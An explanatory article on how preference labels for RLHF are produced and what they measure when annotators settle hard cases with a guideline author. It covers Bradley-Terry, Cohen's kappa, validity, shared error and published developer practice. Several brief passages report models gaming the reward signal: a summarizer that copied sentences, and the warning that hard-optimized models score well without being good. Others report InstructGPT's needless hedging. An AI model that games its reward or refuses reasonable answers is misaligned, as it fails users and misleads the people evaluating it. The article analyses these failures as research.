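# What preference labels measure when annotators settle hard cases together

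## How preference labels are made and used

A preference label records that somebody judged one AI response to a prompt better than another. AI developers collect these labels from annotators, people they pay or recruit, and use them to train language models, the systems that write a chatbot's replies. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. It is appealing because it works for qualities, such as tact, that nobody knows how to write down as a formula.

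Annotators rarely judge by taste alone. They have a set of written instructions, called a guideline, and when it doesn't settle a case they can often ask the guideline author, meaning the researcher, client or policy team that wrote it. Their labels may then record a shared interpretation of a rule, though researchers usually treat the labels as measurements of what people prefer.

In an invented example, a parent asks how much medicine to give a child with a fever but leaves out the child's age. Response A gives a dose, while response B asks for the age first. Under the guideline, annotators should prefer the more helpful and less harmful response. This is a hard case because A answers the question but B might prevent an overdose. The annotators split evenly until the guideline author rules for B. After that, they all pick B and make the same choice on similar questions.

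### From labels to a trained model

RLHF starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The completion names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida and eventually to the rights of plant breeders.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The method has three steps and became the standard recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the base model learned to imitate them from about 13,000 examples.

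Second, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair is a preference label. OpenAI trained a reward model on these labels. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response.

In the third step, the assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point, because a model trained hard enough to maximize a score tends to produce answers that score well without being good. In this step, the annotators' labels affected the assistant only through the reward model.

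Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the labelled pairs directly.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, and they get many preference labels from other AI models instead of people. According to Lambert, developers have not made public how they divide the work between human and AI labels for their latest models.

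### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from "B beat A" to a number, reward models mostly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of the two responses. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap, $r_A - r_B$. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a large positive gap means that A nearly always wins. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scale so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

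Turned around, the formula gives the gap that a given split implies:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

Training reaches that figure by minimizing a penalty. For each label, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. On the 60/40 pair, the average penalty per label is 0.693 if the model sets the gap at zero and 0.673, the lowest possible, if it sets the gap at 0.41. At a gap of 2 the average rises to about 0.93, because the model is very confident in its prediction and 40 of the 100 annotators disagree with it. In practice, few pairs get a hundred labels, so the model has to combine what it learns across similar prompts.

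The formula is usually accompanied by an explanation of why annotators disagree. In Lambert's account, each response has a latent strength, and the preferences people express are a noisy reflection of it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the labels as samples from a population's preferences, with random noise of a particular shape producing the logistic curve. This explanation doesn't include guidelines or rulings. But the fitting procedure doesn't depend on the explanation being true. It will produce a gap for any set of labels, including one in which a ruling has moved everyone to B.

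The label itself also holds little information. Annotators often rate how much better one response is, on a scale of up to eight points in some early work. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that developers usually reduce this rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The label doesn't include the annotator's reason.

### An annotation project, stage by stage

Most published advice on running annotation projects is about labelling in general, of which preference labels are one case. Tseng, Stent and Maida (2020), in *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects*, collected the habits of more than 30 experienced project managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed the literature and then checked 591 papers that introduced text datasets. The two papers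 give fairly consistent advice on how to run a project.

An annotation project begins with the guideline, which ideally has a single owner so that it doesn't contradict itself. In a small pilot, several testers then label the same items separately. Where their labels differ, the managers ask each tester how they read the instructions. Klie and colleagues recommend including as many difficult items as possible, since it is cheaper to discover the fever question in the pilot than halfway through the project.

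Managers then train candidates, often with a screening test. Candidates label items that the managers already have answers for, called gold labels, and those who miss too many aren't hired. Testing continues afterwards. Tseng and colleagues suggest hiding gold items among the ordinary ones, at a rate of at least 5%, so that annotators can't tell when they're being checked.

Once labelling starts, annotators often send in edge cases nobody had reported before, according to practitioners interviewed for *The Grind for Good Data* (2022). Under the Bloomberg procedure, an annotator who meets the fever question sends a query and works on other items in the meantime. The manager replies in writing to the whole workforce, so everyone gets the same answer at the same time.

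The Bloomberg guide separates "updates", which clarify a guideline and leave finished labels valid, from "modifications", which contradict it and may force the team to redo or discard earlier work. The fever ruling fits neither category well. It looks like an update, because the guideline did not cover missing ages and so the ruling contradicts nothing in it. Yet half the existing labels on the question now conflict with the ruling. Rulings on hard cases will tend to have this problem, because the old text allowed both answers.

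After labelling, reviewers inspect a sample of the work, usually starting with items on which annotators disagreed. In a step called adjudication, the team chooses a final label for each item with conflicting labels, either by majority vote or by handing the item to an expert. A vote can't settle an even split, so the fever question would go to the expert, who may well be the guideline author again.

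It is hard to say how many projects do all this. Among the papers with human annotation that Klie and colleagues examined, 22% mentioned a pilot, 18% mentioned training and 10% mentioned refining the guideline or the set of labels. Where adjudication applied, 34% used majority voting and 14% used an expert, while 46% did not explain how they had settled disagreements. These figures count only what authors reported, so the real rates of these practices are probably higher. The 46% is still striking, because the method of settling disagreements partly determines what a label means.

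The Bloomberg managers would not, however, encourage questions when a project calls for subjective judgment, or when several annotators label the same items as a check on each other, because the extra guidance skews the results. Preference labeling often involves both. OpenAI nonetheless answered its annotators' questions in a shared chat room and reported how often the annotators agreed.

### Measuring agreement

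The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators each judge the same 100 pairs of responses:

| | Second annotator picks A | Second annotator picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator picks B | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 pairs, or 80%. Some of that is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

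$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator picks each response. The first annotator picks A 60% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance both would pick A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both would pick B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. $p_e$ is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

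Correcting for chance can lower the agreement score substantially. If each annotator picked A on 80 of the 100 pairs and they still agreed on 80, the agreement expected by chance would be 68% and kappa would fall to 0.375.

Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement was about 50%, which is plausible if annotators favored neither position on the screen, kappa was roughly 0.45. On a popular scale, anything from 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate", though Klie and colleagues point out that such cut-offs are arbitrary.

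Both measures give the same score whether two annotators agree because they like the same things or because they read the same reply in the chat room.

### Two readings of a label

On the first interpretation, each label is a separate, noisy measurement of a preference the annotator already has. The annotator likes one response better and says so, with occasional errors from haste or a misread sentence. Annotators make these errors independently, which matters because averaging over many annotators removes only the errors they don't share.

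On the second reading, the annotator applies a rule whose meaning they have settled with others, such as colleagues, reviewers or the guideline author. The annotator can still make a mistake, but a label made correctly reflects the agreed interpretation.

The two readings predict different results when the people involved are replaced. If another annotator who has received the same rulings takes over, the label should stay the same on the second reading but may well change on the first. If the guideline author is replaced by one who would have ruled for A, the fever labels would flip on the second reading. On the first, they would stay the same because no annotator's own preference has changed.

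*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a related distinction between three roles annotators might have. They might extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Extension is compatible with the second reading of preference labels but differs from it, because an annotator who privately guesses what the designers want is extending their judgment without having settled anything with anyone. A survey of community opinion needs something close to the first reading. Coyne therefore thinks that gold labels written by designers suit extension but not finding out what a population prefers.

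One of Coyne's own examples is whether a model has a medical dosage right. Designers have no advantage over annotators on this question of fact, so the labels should count as evidence. The fever question is somewhat different. The annotators may agree on the correct dose for any given age, but they are split over whether an assistant should name a dose before it knows the age. That is at least partly a question of policy, which a guideline author can decide.

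The first reading also assumes that annotators already have a preference before they compare the responses, which is doubtful even when no ruling is involved. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), when each response has strengths and weaknesses, annotators construct a judgment from whichever aspect happens to stand out. The paper also notes that annotators can share values and still disagree over what a word like "helpful" means. A ruling can settle that disagreement without changing anyone's values.

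One dataset can hold both kinds of label. A choice between two birthday poems may be purely a matter of taste, and the next item may be the fever question. Vague instructions make the mixture worse. Coyne expects them to produce a "fragmented hodgepodge" in which some annotators follow the designers' wishes and others follow their own standards. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their innate values.

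The stored data rarely show whether a label reflects the annotator's own judgment or a ruling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction, gives the usual format as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. It adds that such data are judgments made under instructions, but the format has no field for the instructions or for any ruling. If one annotator picked B out of personal caution and another picked B because the guideline author had said to, the two records are identical.

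## What shared interpretation does to reliability and validity

Political scientists have developed a careful vocabulary for measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy. That vocabulary also applies to preference labels, because nobody can directly observe that one response is "better" either.

### Measurement in four stages

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is the one explicit definition a researcher chooses from those meanings. An indicator is a procedure for scoring cases against that definition, and the scores are the results. Measurement is valid when the scores capture the ideas in the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier treat disputes over the definition itself as important but separate from validity.

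*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to the evaluation of AI systems. Its four processes are defining the concept, building an instrument to measure it, applying the instrument, and questioning the results. It lists annotation guidelines among the instruments. In its main example, researchers measure how much of a model's output demeans social groups. They first choose the groups and list the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. They then write a guideline that defines each pattern and gives examples and counterexamples.

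For preference labels, the systematized concept would be an explicit account of "better", including how to trade helpfulness against harm. The guideline is the instrument and the labels are the scores. Wallach and colleagues say machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad idea to an instrument without defining the concept. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of asking crowdworkers whether an output is stereotyping before anyone has settled what stereotyping is. The crowdworkers then have to rely on their own understanding, and they may disagree about, for example, whether a true generalization about a group counts.

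Something similar has happened with preference data. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a dataset for which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic's researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

A ruling made while annotators are applying the instrument can change either of the earlier stages, and annotators get the same message in both cases. If the guideline author had always thought that an assistant should ask for a child's age before naming a dose but forgot to write it down, the ruling corrects the instrument. If nobody had decided how to weigh a quick answer against the risk of an overdose, the ruling settles part of what "better" means.

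Researchers can legitimately change a definition partway through. Adcock and Collier expect them to revise their concepts in light of the scores, and describe a case from the study of democracy. Some elected governments in Central and South America had little authority over their armed forces, yet they scored well under definitions based on electoral procedure. Scholars therefore added a requirement that the elected government have real power to rule, and they did so in print, where others could object. A ruling in a project's chat room can make the same kind of change without anyone outside the project seeing it. This matters because Wallach and colleagues want explicit definitions partly so that people outside machine learning can argue over them.

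### Five sources of annotation problems

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, apply this way of thinking to annotation in general. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality from 1972 to 2026 and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. All ten had labelled data, and nine had also managed projects. They were all researchers based in North America, so the interviews are weaker evidence about commercial labelling firms.

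From this material the paper distinguishes five sources of annotation problems. The fever question can illustrate each of them:

| Source | What goes wrong | In the fever example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator doesn't follow the instructions | An annotator overlooks the ruling and picks A |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't contain enough information | The guideline doesn't cover missing ages |
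| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | Annotators must judge whether the dose is correct without knowing the age |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs | Annotators differ on how much risk a quick answer is worth |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator supplies the label | The project wants parents' views but recruits students |

The original even split could have come from ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity or some mixture of them. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay for them, although widespread disagreement more likely results from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

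A ruling is an obvious remedy for ambiguity. For subjectivity, Harvey and colleagues also suggest better instructions or refined categories. That makes sense if the goal is to have everyone apply one standard. But if the goal is to find out what people prefer, instructions that remove the differences between annotators also remove what the project was meant to measure.

### Repeating a label

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity as whether it is right. The paper emphasizes test-retest reliability, which means that if the thing being measured hasn't changed, measuring it again later should give the same result. One example is a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, calculated from pupils' test results, went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teachers seldom change that much in a year, so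 the score was probably measuring something else.

Retesting preference labels is simple. Researchers show an annotator the same two responses again a few weeks later and compare the choices, but hardly anyone does this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found retests in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, and one of their interviewees seemed not to have heard of the idea.

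Retests help separate two kinds of disagreement. An annotator who differs from her colleagues but repeats her own choices probably holds a different view, while one who contradicts herself is more likely to be guessing or tired.

Retest results are hard to interpret unless the project has recorded the date of every ruling. If the fever ruling comes between the two sittings, an annotator may pick A the first time and B the second, and look unreliable despite following her instructions both times. Jacobs and Wallach note that repeated measurements can differ because the thing being measured has changed, as when people get shorter with age. If both sittings come after the ruling, she will probably pick B twice, but perhaps only because she remembers the ruling.

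### Checking what a label means

Validity takes more work to establish than reliability. Jacobs and Wallach use "construct" for the unobservable thing a researcher wants to measure, and "construct validity" for the overall case that the measurements capture it. In their view, construct validity is a matter of degree, and researchers support it with several kinds of evidence.

A measurement has content validity if it includes everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. That measure therefore includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. A preference guideline that covers helpfulness and harm but omits honesty would have a similar gap.

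Content validity also depends on how the parts fit together, which Jacobs and Wallach call structural validity. The fever ruling affects structural validity because it determines how helpfulness and harm combine when they conflict. An outside reviewer who has only the guideline can't assess it. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had people who knew the relevant theory rate each label category for clarity and fit with the theory. A project could do the same with its rulings, perhaps asking pediatric nurses to rate the one about fever.

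Other checks compare the labels with something else:

- *Convergent validity* means that the labels match other, already validated measurements of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that matching results can be misleading, since COMPAS scores would probably match those of any other tool that counts arrests. Likewise, two teams that had both received the fever ruling would match on fever questions whether or not the ruling was a good one.
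- *Discriminant validity* means that the labels don't track things they shouldn't. Harvey and colleagues mention research on language-understanding benchmarks in which a model could identify the annotator who had written an example. If a model could similarly identify which team had labelled a pair of responses, the labels would contain something about the team as well as the responses.
- *Predictive validity* means that the labels predict relevant outcomes outside the labelling project. For the fever question, this might be whether parents who receive answers like B make fewer dosing mistakes.

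Predictive validity is easy to confuse with a model's accuracy on new labels. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees thought labels were valid if a model trained on them was accurate. After the fever ruling, every annotator picks B, so a reward model could predict new fever labels almost perfectly. It would have learned the ruling, and its accuracy would be no evidence about the parents.

The most common and least formal check is to look over a sample of labels to see whether they seem right, which eight of the ten interviewees did. Measurement theorists call this checking face validity. It can help catch careless work, but when the reviewer wrote the guidelines, labels that follow their own rulings are bound to look right.

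### The arithmetic of shared error

Annotation teams mostly rely on agreement, which is easy to calculate and doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Several of the managers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. They pursued it anyway because they felt that others wouldn't accept their data without it.

Trying to raise agreement can make the data worse. One interviewee had worked on a project that looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team had annotators judge longer stretches of text to raise agreement. An exchange with three references to a woman wanting sex then counted once instead of three times. The interviewee thought this lost something important, because repeating a claim increases its effect on listeners.

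Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if different annotators consistently give similar labels, they have probably come to understand the guideline in a similar way. But their labels can still be wrong, as two witnesses to the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong about what happened.

The effect of shared error can be worked out from a simple model of measurement. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of height. Each reading is the true height plus an error:

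$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

If the errors are independent and average zero, the mean approaches the true height as the number of readings grows. But both men and women overstate their height on dating profiles, men by more, so averaging a million profiles still gives a figure that is too high.

Now suppose that $k$ annotators each rate how much better B is than A. Their errors have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the sum of the errors has $k$ terms for the individual annotators and $k(k-1)$ terms for the overlap between them. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

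$$\text{Var}(\bar{\epsilon}) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)r]$$

With independent errors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/k$. The number of independent annotators who would give the same precision is therefore

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Five annotators with $r = 0.6$ count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more annotators helps surprisingly little:

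| Correlation of errors | 5 annotators count as | 50 annotators count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If all annotators have the same error variance and every pair's errors have the same positive correlation $r$, then no number of annotators is equivalent to more than $1/r$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, fifty annotators are equivalent to fewer than nine. Real annotators will differ in both respects, so these figures are only a guide.

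Unfortunately, a project can't find $r$ by looking at how often its annotators agree. Suppose that each rating is the sum of three independent parts: the true difference between the responses, an error that the whole team shares, and an error of the annotator's own. In two invented projects, the variances might be as follows:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True differences | 0.80 | 0.30 |
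| Shared error | 0 | 0.50 |
| Individual error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between two annotators' ratings | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Error variance after averaging five annotators | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The annotators agree equally well in both projects, because true differences and shared error both make their ratings move together. Averaging five annotators nearly eliminates the error in the first project, but in the second the remaining error is larger than the true differences. Using Cohen's kappa doesn't change this, because it corrects only for chance agreement, and annotators who follow the same ruling don't agree by chance.

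Whether a shared ruling counts as an error depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. If they are supposed to measure what parents want, a ruling that departs from that is an error shared by every annotator. If they are supposed to record how the guideline author wants hard cases handled, the same ruling is correct, and there is no error for averaging to remove.

### Agreement within a team and across teams

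Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, splits the variation in a set of scores into its sources. The researcher then decides which sources count as signal, depending on what the scores are for.

Take another invented project, in which annotators in several teams rate how much better B is than A. Each team settles its own hard cases. The total variance is 1, made up of four parts:

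- Items account for 0.50. This is the part of the differences between pairs of responses that all teams recognize.
- Item by team accounts for 0.25. It reflects how one team reads particular items differently from other teams, for instance because of its rulings.
- Item by annotator accounts for 0.15. It reflects the stable views of individual annotators that their teammates don't share.
- The residual is 0.10 and covers passing mistakes.

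Five annotators from one team rate each item, and the project averages their ratings. Averaging divides the last two parts by five, leaving (0.15 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.05. It doesn't change the team's part, because all five annotators belong to the same team.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the remaining variance that counts as signal. If only this team's interpretation matters, the team's part is signal:

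$$\frac{0.50+0.25}{0.50+0.25+0.05} = 0.94$$

If the result should hold for other teams too, the team's part is error:

$$\frac{0.50}{0.50+0.25+0.05} = 0.63$$

Both figures come from the same ratings. A developer that wants annotators to apply its own policy could reasonably cite 0.94, but one that describes the ratings as what people prefer should at least use 0.63.

Adding annotators from the same team wouldn't close the gap, since even fifty would raise the second coefficient only to 0.66. Taking five annotators from five different teams would raise it to 0.83 with no extra ratings, because averaging would then also reduce the variance due to teams.

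To estimate the four parts, a project needs repeated ratings of different kinds. In this example, the correlations would be:

| Two ratings of the same items by | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same annotator at different times | 0.90 |
| Two annotators in one team | 0.75 |
| Two annotators in different teams | 0.50 |

The drop from 0.75 to 0.50 is the part specific to the team. A project with only one team can measure the 0.75 but not how much of it other teams would share. Measuring that requires several teams to label the same items, as six teams did in an experiment by Lee and colleagues. The teams also need to be separate, because if one guideline author answers questions for all of them, that author's rulings will contribute to the 0.50.

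### Separate coding and negotiated coding

Researchers who study texts have argued for decades over whether the people labelling them, usually called coders, should talk to each other.

Content analysis, which turns texts into data for statistics, has a strict standard for reliability. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) ask whether another set of people with the same instructions would produce the same data. The coders therefore have to work independently, and they should be ordinary enough that a researcher could find similar people elsewhere. In the paper's example, five trained people separately read newspaper articles about an election and judged how strong the challenger looked. Their agreement was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no reliability. The paper calls this modest.

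Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, adds that coders should be "informed by identical written coding instructions, and only these". If they discuss how to read the instructions or settle doubts by consensus, agreement becomes "deceptively higher" and is no longer evidence that others could reproduce the data. Thorough but undocumented training has the same effect. ATLAS.ti's *Inter-coder Agreement (ICA)*, a manual for text-analysis software, likewise recommends testing a finished set of categories with coders independent of the person who developed it.

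By this standard, the agreement figures from a project with a busy chat room don't measure reliability. But Krippendorff's rule leaves room for rulings. It applies to the data used to test reliability, which can be a sample of the whole, and it permits any shared understanding that the researcher can pass on to others. A project could answer annotators' questions during most of the work, write every ruling into the guideline, and then give the revised guideline to annotators who had never been in the chat room. If they picked B on new fever questions, the written ruling would be enough to reproduce the labels. If they split evenly again, the original team must have been relying on something the guideline didn't contain.

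Qualitative researchers tend to regard the researcher as the measuring instrument, and some doubt that a reliability score means much for their work. Others use negotiated coding, in which team members code separately, compare their results, explain their reasons and try to agree on a reading. As Wan and colleagues describe it, the discussion may lead to new categories or clearer definitions, and a team sometimes keeps two conflicting readings if both seem sound.

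The two approaches can work in sequence. Wan and colleagues mention a project in which annotators labelled 100 tweets as ironic or not, with a kappa of 0.37. After a discussion, the researchers refined their definition of irony and added an "ambiguous" label. Two experts then independently labelled the full dataset and reached a kappa of 0.92. The discussion alone can't explain the improvement, since the categories and the set of tweets also changed. The 0.92 is good evidence for the new definition if the experts worked only from the written version, and weaker if they had joined the discussion.

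Negotiation makes sense in qualitative research partly because the people who discuss a passage usually also write the final analysis, where they can explain how they reached their reading. Preference annotators generally submit only a choice between A and B, with no record of the discussion behind it. When their project also reports an agreement figure, it is applying a statistic designed for independent annotators to labels that were negotiated.

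Wan and colleagues propose having annotators give reasons for their choices. In their imagined example, three people must pick the more harmful of two explanations of card skimming, a way of stealing credit card details. A lawyer picks the first because it describes the crime too explicitly, and a social worker picks it for much the same reason. A journalist picks the second because it has no tone of warning. The labels alone would show only a two-to-one split. With the reasons attached, a guideline author could see that the annotators disagree about whether detail or a missing warning does more harm, and could rule on that or leave both views in the data.

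### Is consultation just calibration?

A project manager might reply that this makes too much of an ordinary practice, since every instrument needs calibration. Manufacturers adjust kitchen scales to match one another, and nobody trusts the scales less for it. Asking questions calibrates annotators in the same way. Without that calibration, much of their disagreement would come from misreading the guideline and would be useless.

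The last point is right, and it is a good reason to answer annotators' questions. But a manufacturer adjusts scales to a reference weight whose mass doesn't depend on what the scales read, so it matters what standard the annotators are adjusted to.

Hard cases sometimes have a suitable reference. If annotators are unsure whether a dose is safe for a six-year-old, the guideline author can look it up in a medical source, and anyone can check the ruling against that source. When the labels are meant to extend the developer's own policy, the guideline author's considered view is the reference, so consulting the author is calibration. The labels then measure how well responses fit the policy.

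The comparison fails when the labels are meant to measure what people in general prefer. The guideline author is one person and has no special knowledge of everyone else's preferences. Adjusting all the annotators to match the author is like setting every clock in a building by the manager's watch. The clocks will agree, but their agreement is not evidence that they show the right time. Krippendorff would prefer to test accuracy against a trusted standard, but he notes that most coding doesn't have one.

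The manager can reply more convincingly that physical standards are partly conventions too. People had to agree on the length of a meter, and that doesn't make measurements in meters any worse. Perhaps a ruling is the same kind of convention and fixes what "better" means for the project.

This defends rulings, provided that the developer describes the labels as measuring "better" in the project's sense. A convention about length is useful because laboratories that have never been in contact can follow the written definition and get the same result. This suggests testing whether separate teams of annotators who follow the written rulings give the same labels.

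If the teams work from the same guideline, including its written rulings, their agreement shows that the text is clear enough to reproduce the labels. That mostly answers the worry when the labels are meant to apply the developer's own policy. If each team has only the original guideline and settles its own hard cases, agreement is stronger evidence, because no single ruling could have produced it. The teams could still share a mistake, especially if one company recruited and trained them all. To learn what parents prefer on the fever question, a developer would have to ask parents who had never seen the ruling, and some of them might have no settled preference.

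## What AI developers report about their annotators

Comparing separate teams of annotators would be the cleanest way to test how far labels depend on rulings. AI developers' papers offer weaker evidence, but they describe who wrote the guideline, who explained it and how the researchers chose the annotators. Five papers from 2019 to 2022 are especially informative. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue stories and summarize articles in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) concentrated on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a general assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At DeepMind, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues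 (2022) trained Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web for evidence, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

### Who decides what the guideline means

Researchers wrote the instructions in these projects. They differed mainly in how much they went on explaining once the annotators had started work.

Ziegler and colleagues used annotators from Scale AI, a labelling company, to pick the best of four responses. The researchers explained the task with written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. A labelled example can settle a hard case in advance. If the fever question had been among the 100, the annotators would have known which answer the researchers wanted without asking.

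For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The finished model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and annotators preferred its summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers suspect that some annotators used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, though nobody had ruled that copying was good. If several annotators adopted this shortcut without consulting each other, they shared an error, so keeping annotators apart doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

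For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues worked much more closely with their annotators, a practice they trace to the 2020 summarization project. They kept the team to about 40 contractors partly because a small group is easier to talk to. They trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, reports that the contractors' preferences were influenced by the instructions, by who gave them and by the fact that this was a paid job. It adds that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about edge cases.

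Those instructions changed as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. At one stage contractors had to judge whether a response was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the response. In a larger change, contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that order in the final evaluations.

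This could reverse the fever label. Response A gives a dose immediately, so it has a good chance of winning under the training instructions. The evaluation instructions allow a much more helpful response to win despite being slightly more harmful, except on high-stakes subjects. Medical advice is a listed example, so B should win if annotators think A is riskier. The same contractor could pick A in the first phase and B in the second, even if her opinion of both responses stayed the same.

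Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that this instruction is partly to blame for InstructGPT's hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers didn't test the idea by training a model without the instruction, but it is plausible. If contractors favored cautious answers, the reward model would learn to score them highly, and the assistant would produce more of them.

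Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to test training techniques, not to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

In practice the researchers gave a fair amount of guidance. The main text of their paper describes a Slack channel where selected crowdworkers could raise problems and the researchers could check that the pay was fair. According to an appendix, the researchers also used the channel every day to announce tasks and give guidance, and discussed difficult edge cases with the group as they came up. These crowdworkers came largely from the most prolific annotators, about 20 of whom had produced roughly 80% of the data. An answer in the channel could therefore affect much of the dataset even though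 most crowdworkers never saw it.

The expanded written instructions were also quite directive. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. Asking the user to describe the pets is a poor response, because the assistant can start helping without a description and should ask only for relevant information. On important or sensitive questions, the assistant should be humbler and encourage the user to consult an expert. A child's age is relevant to a dose of medicine, so these instructions favor B before anyone raises the fever question on Slack.

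The paper reproduces one of the Slack messages, in which the researchers suggested that crowdworkers treat factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. This was one of several ideas to try, but it comes close to a ruling on what "harmful" means. A crowdworker who hadn't read the message might well have applied the word only to insults and dangerous advice.

Glaese and colleagues defined more of what good behavior meant before annotation began, dividing it into 23 short rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. They based many of the rules on published classifications of harm and consulted an in-house legal expert about medical, legal and financial advice. Annotators then tried to make the model, Sparrow, break a particular rule and judged whether they had succeeded. In a separate task, they picked the best of several responses.

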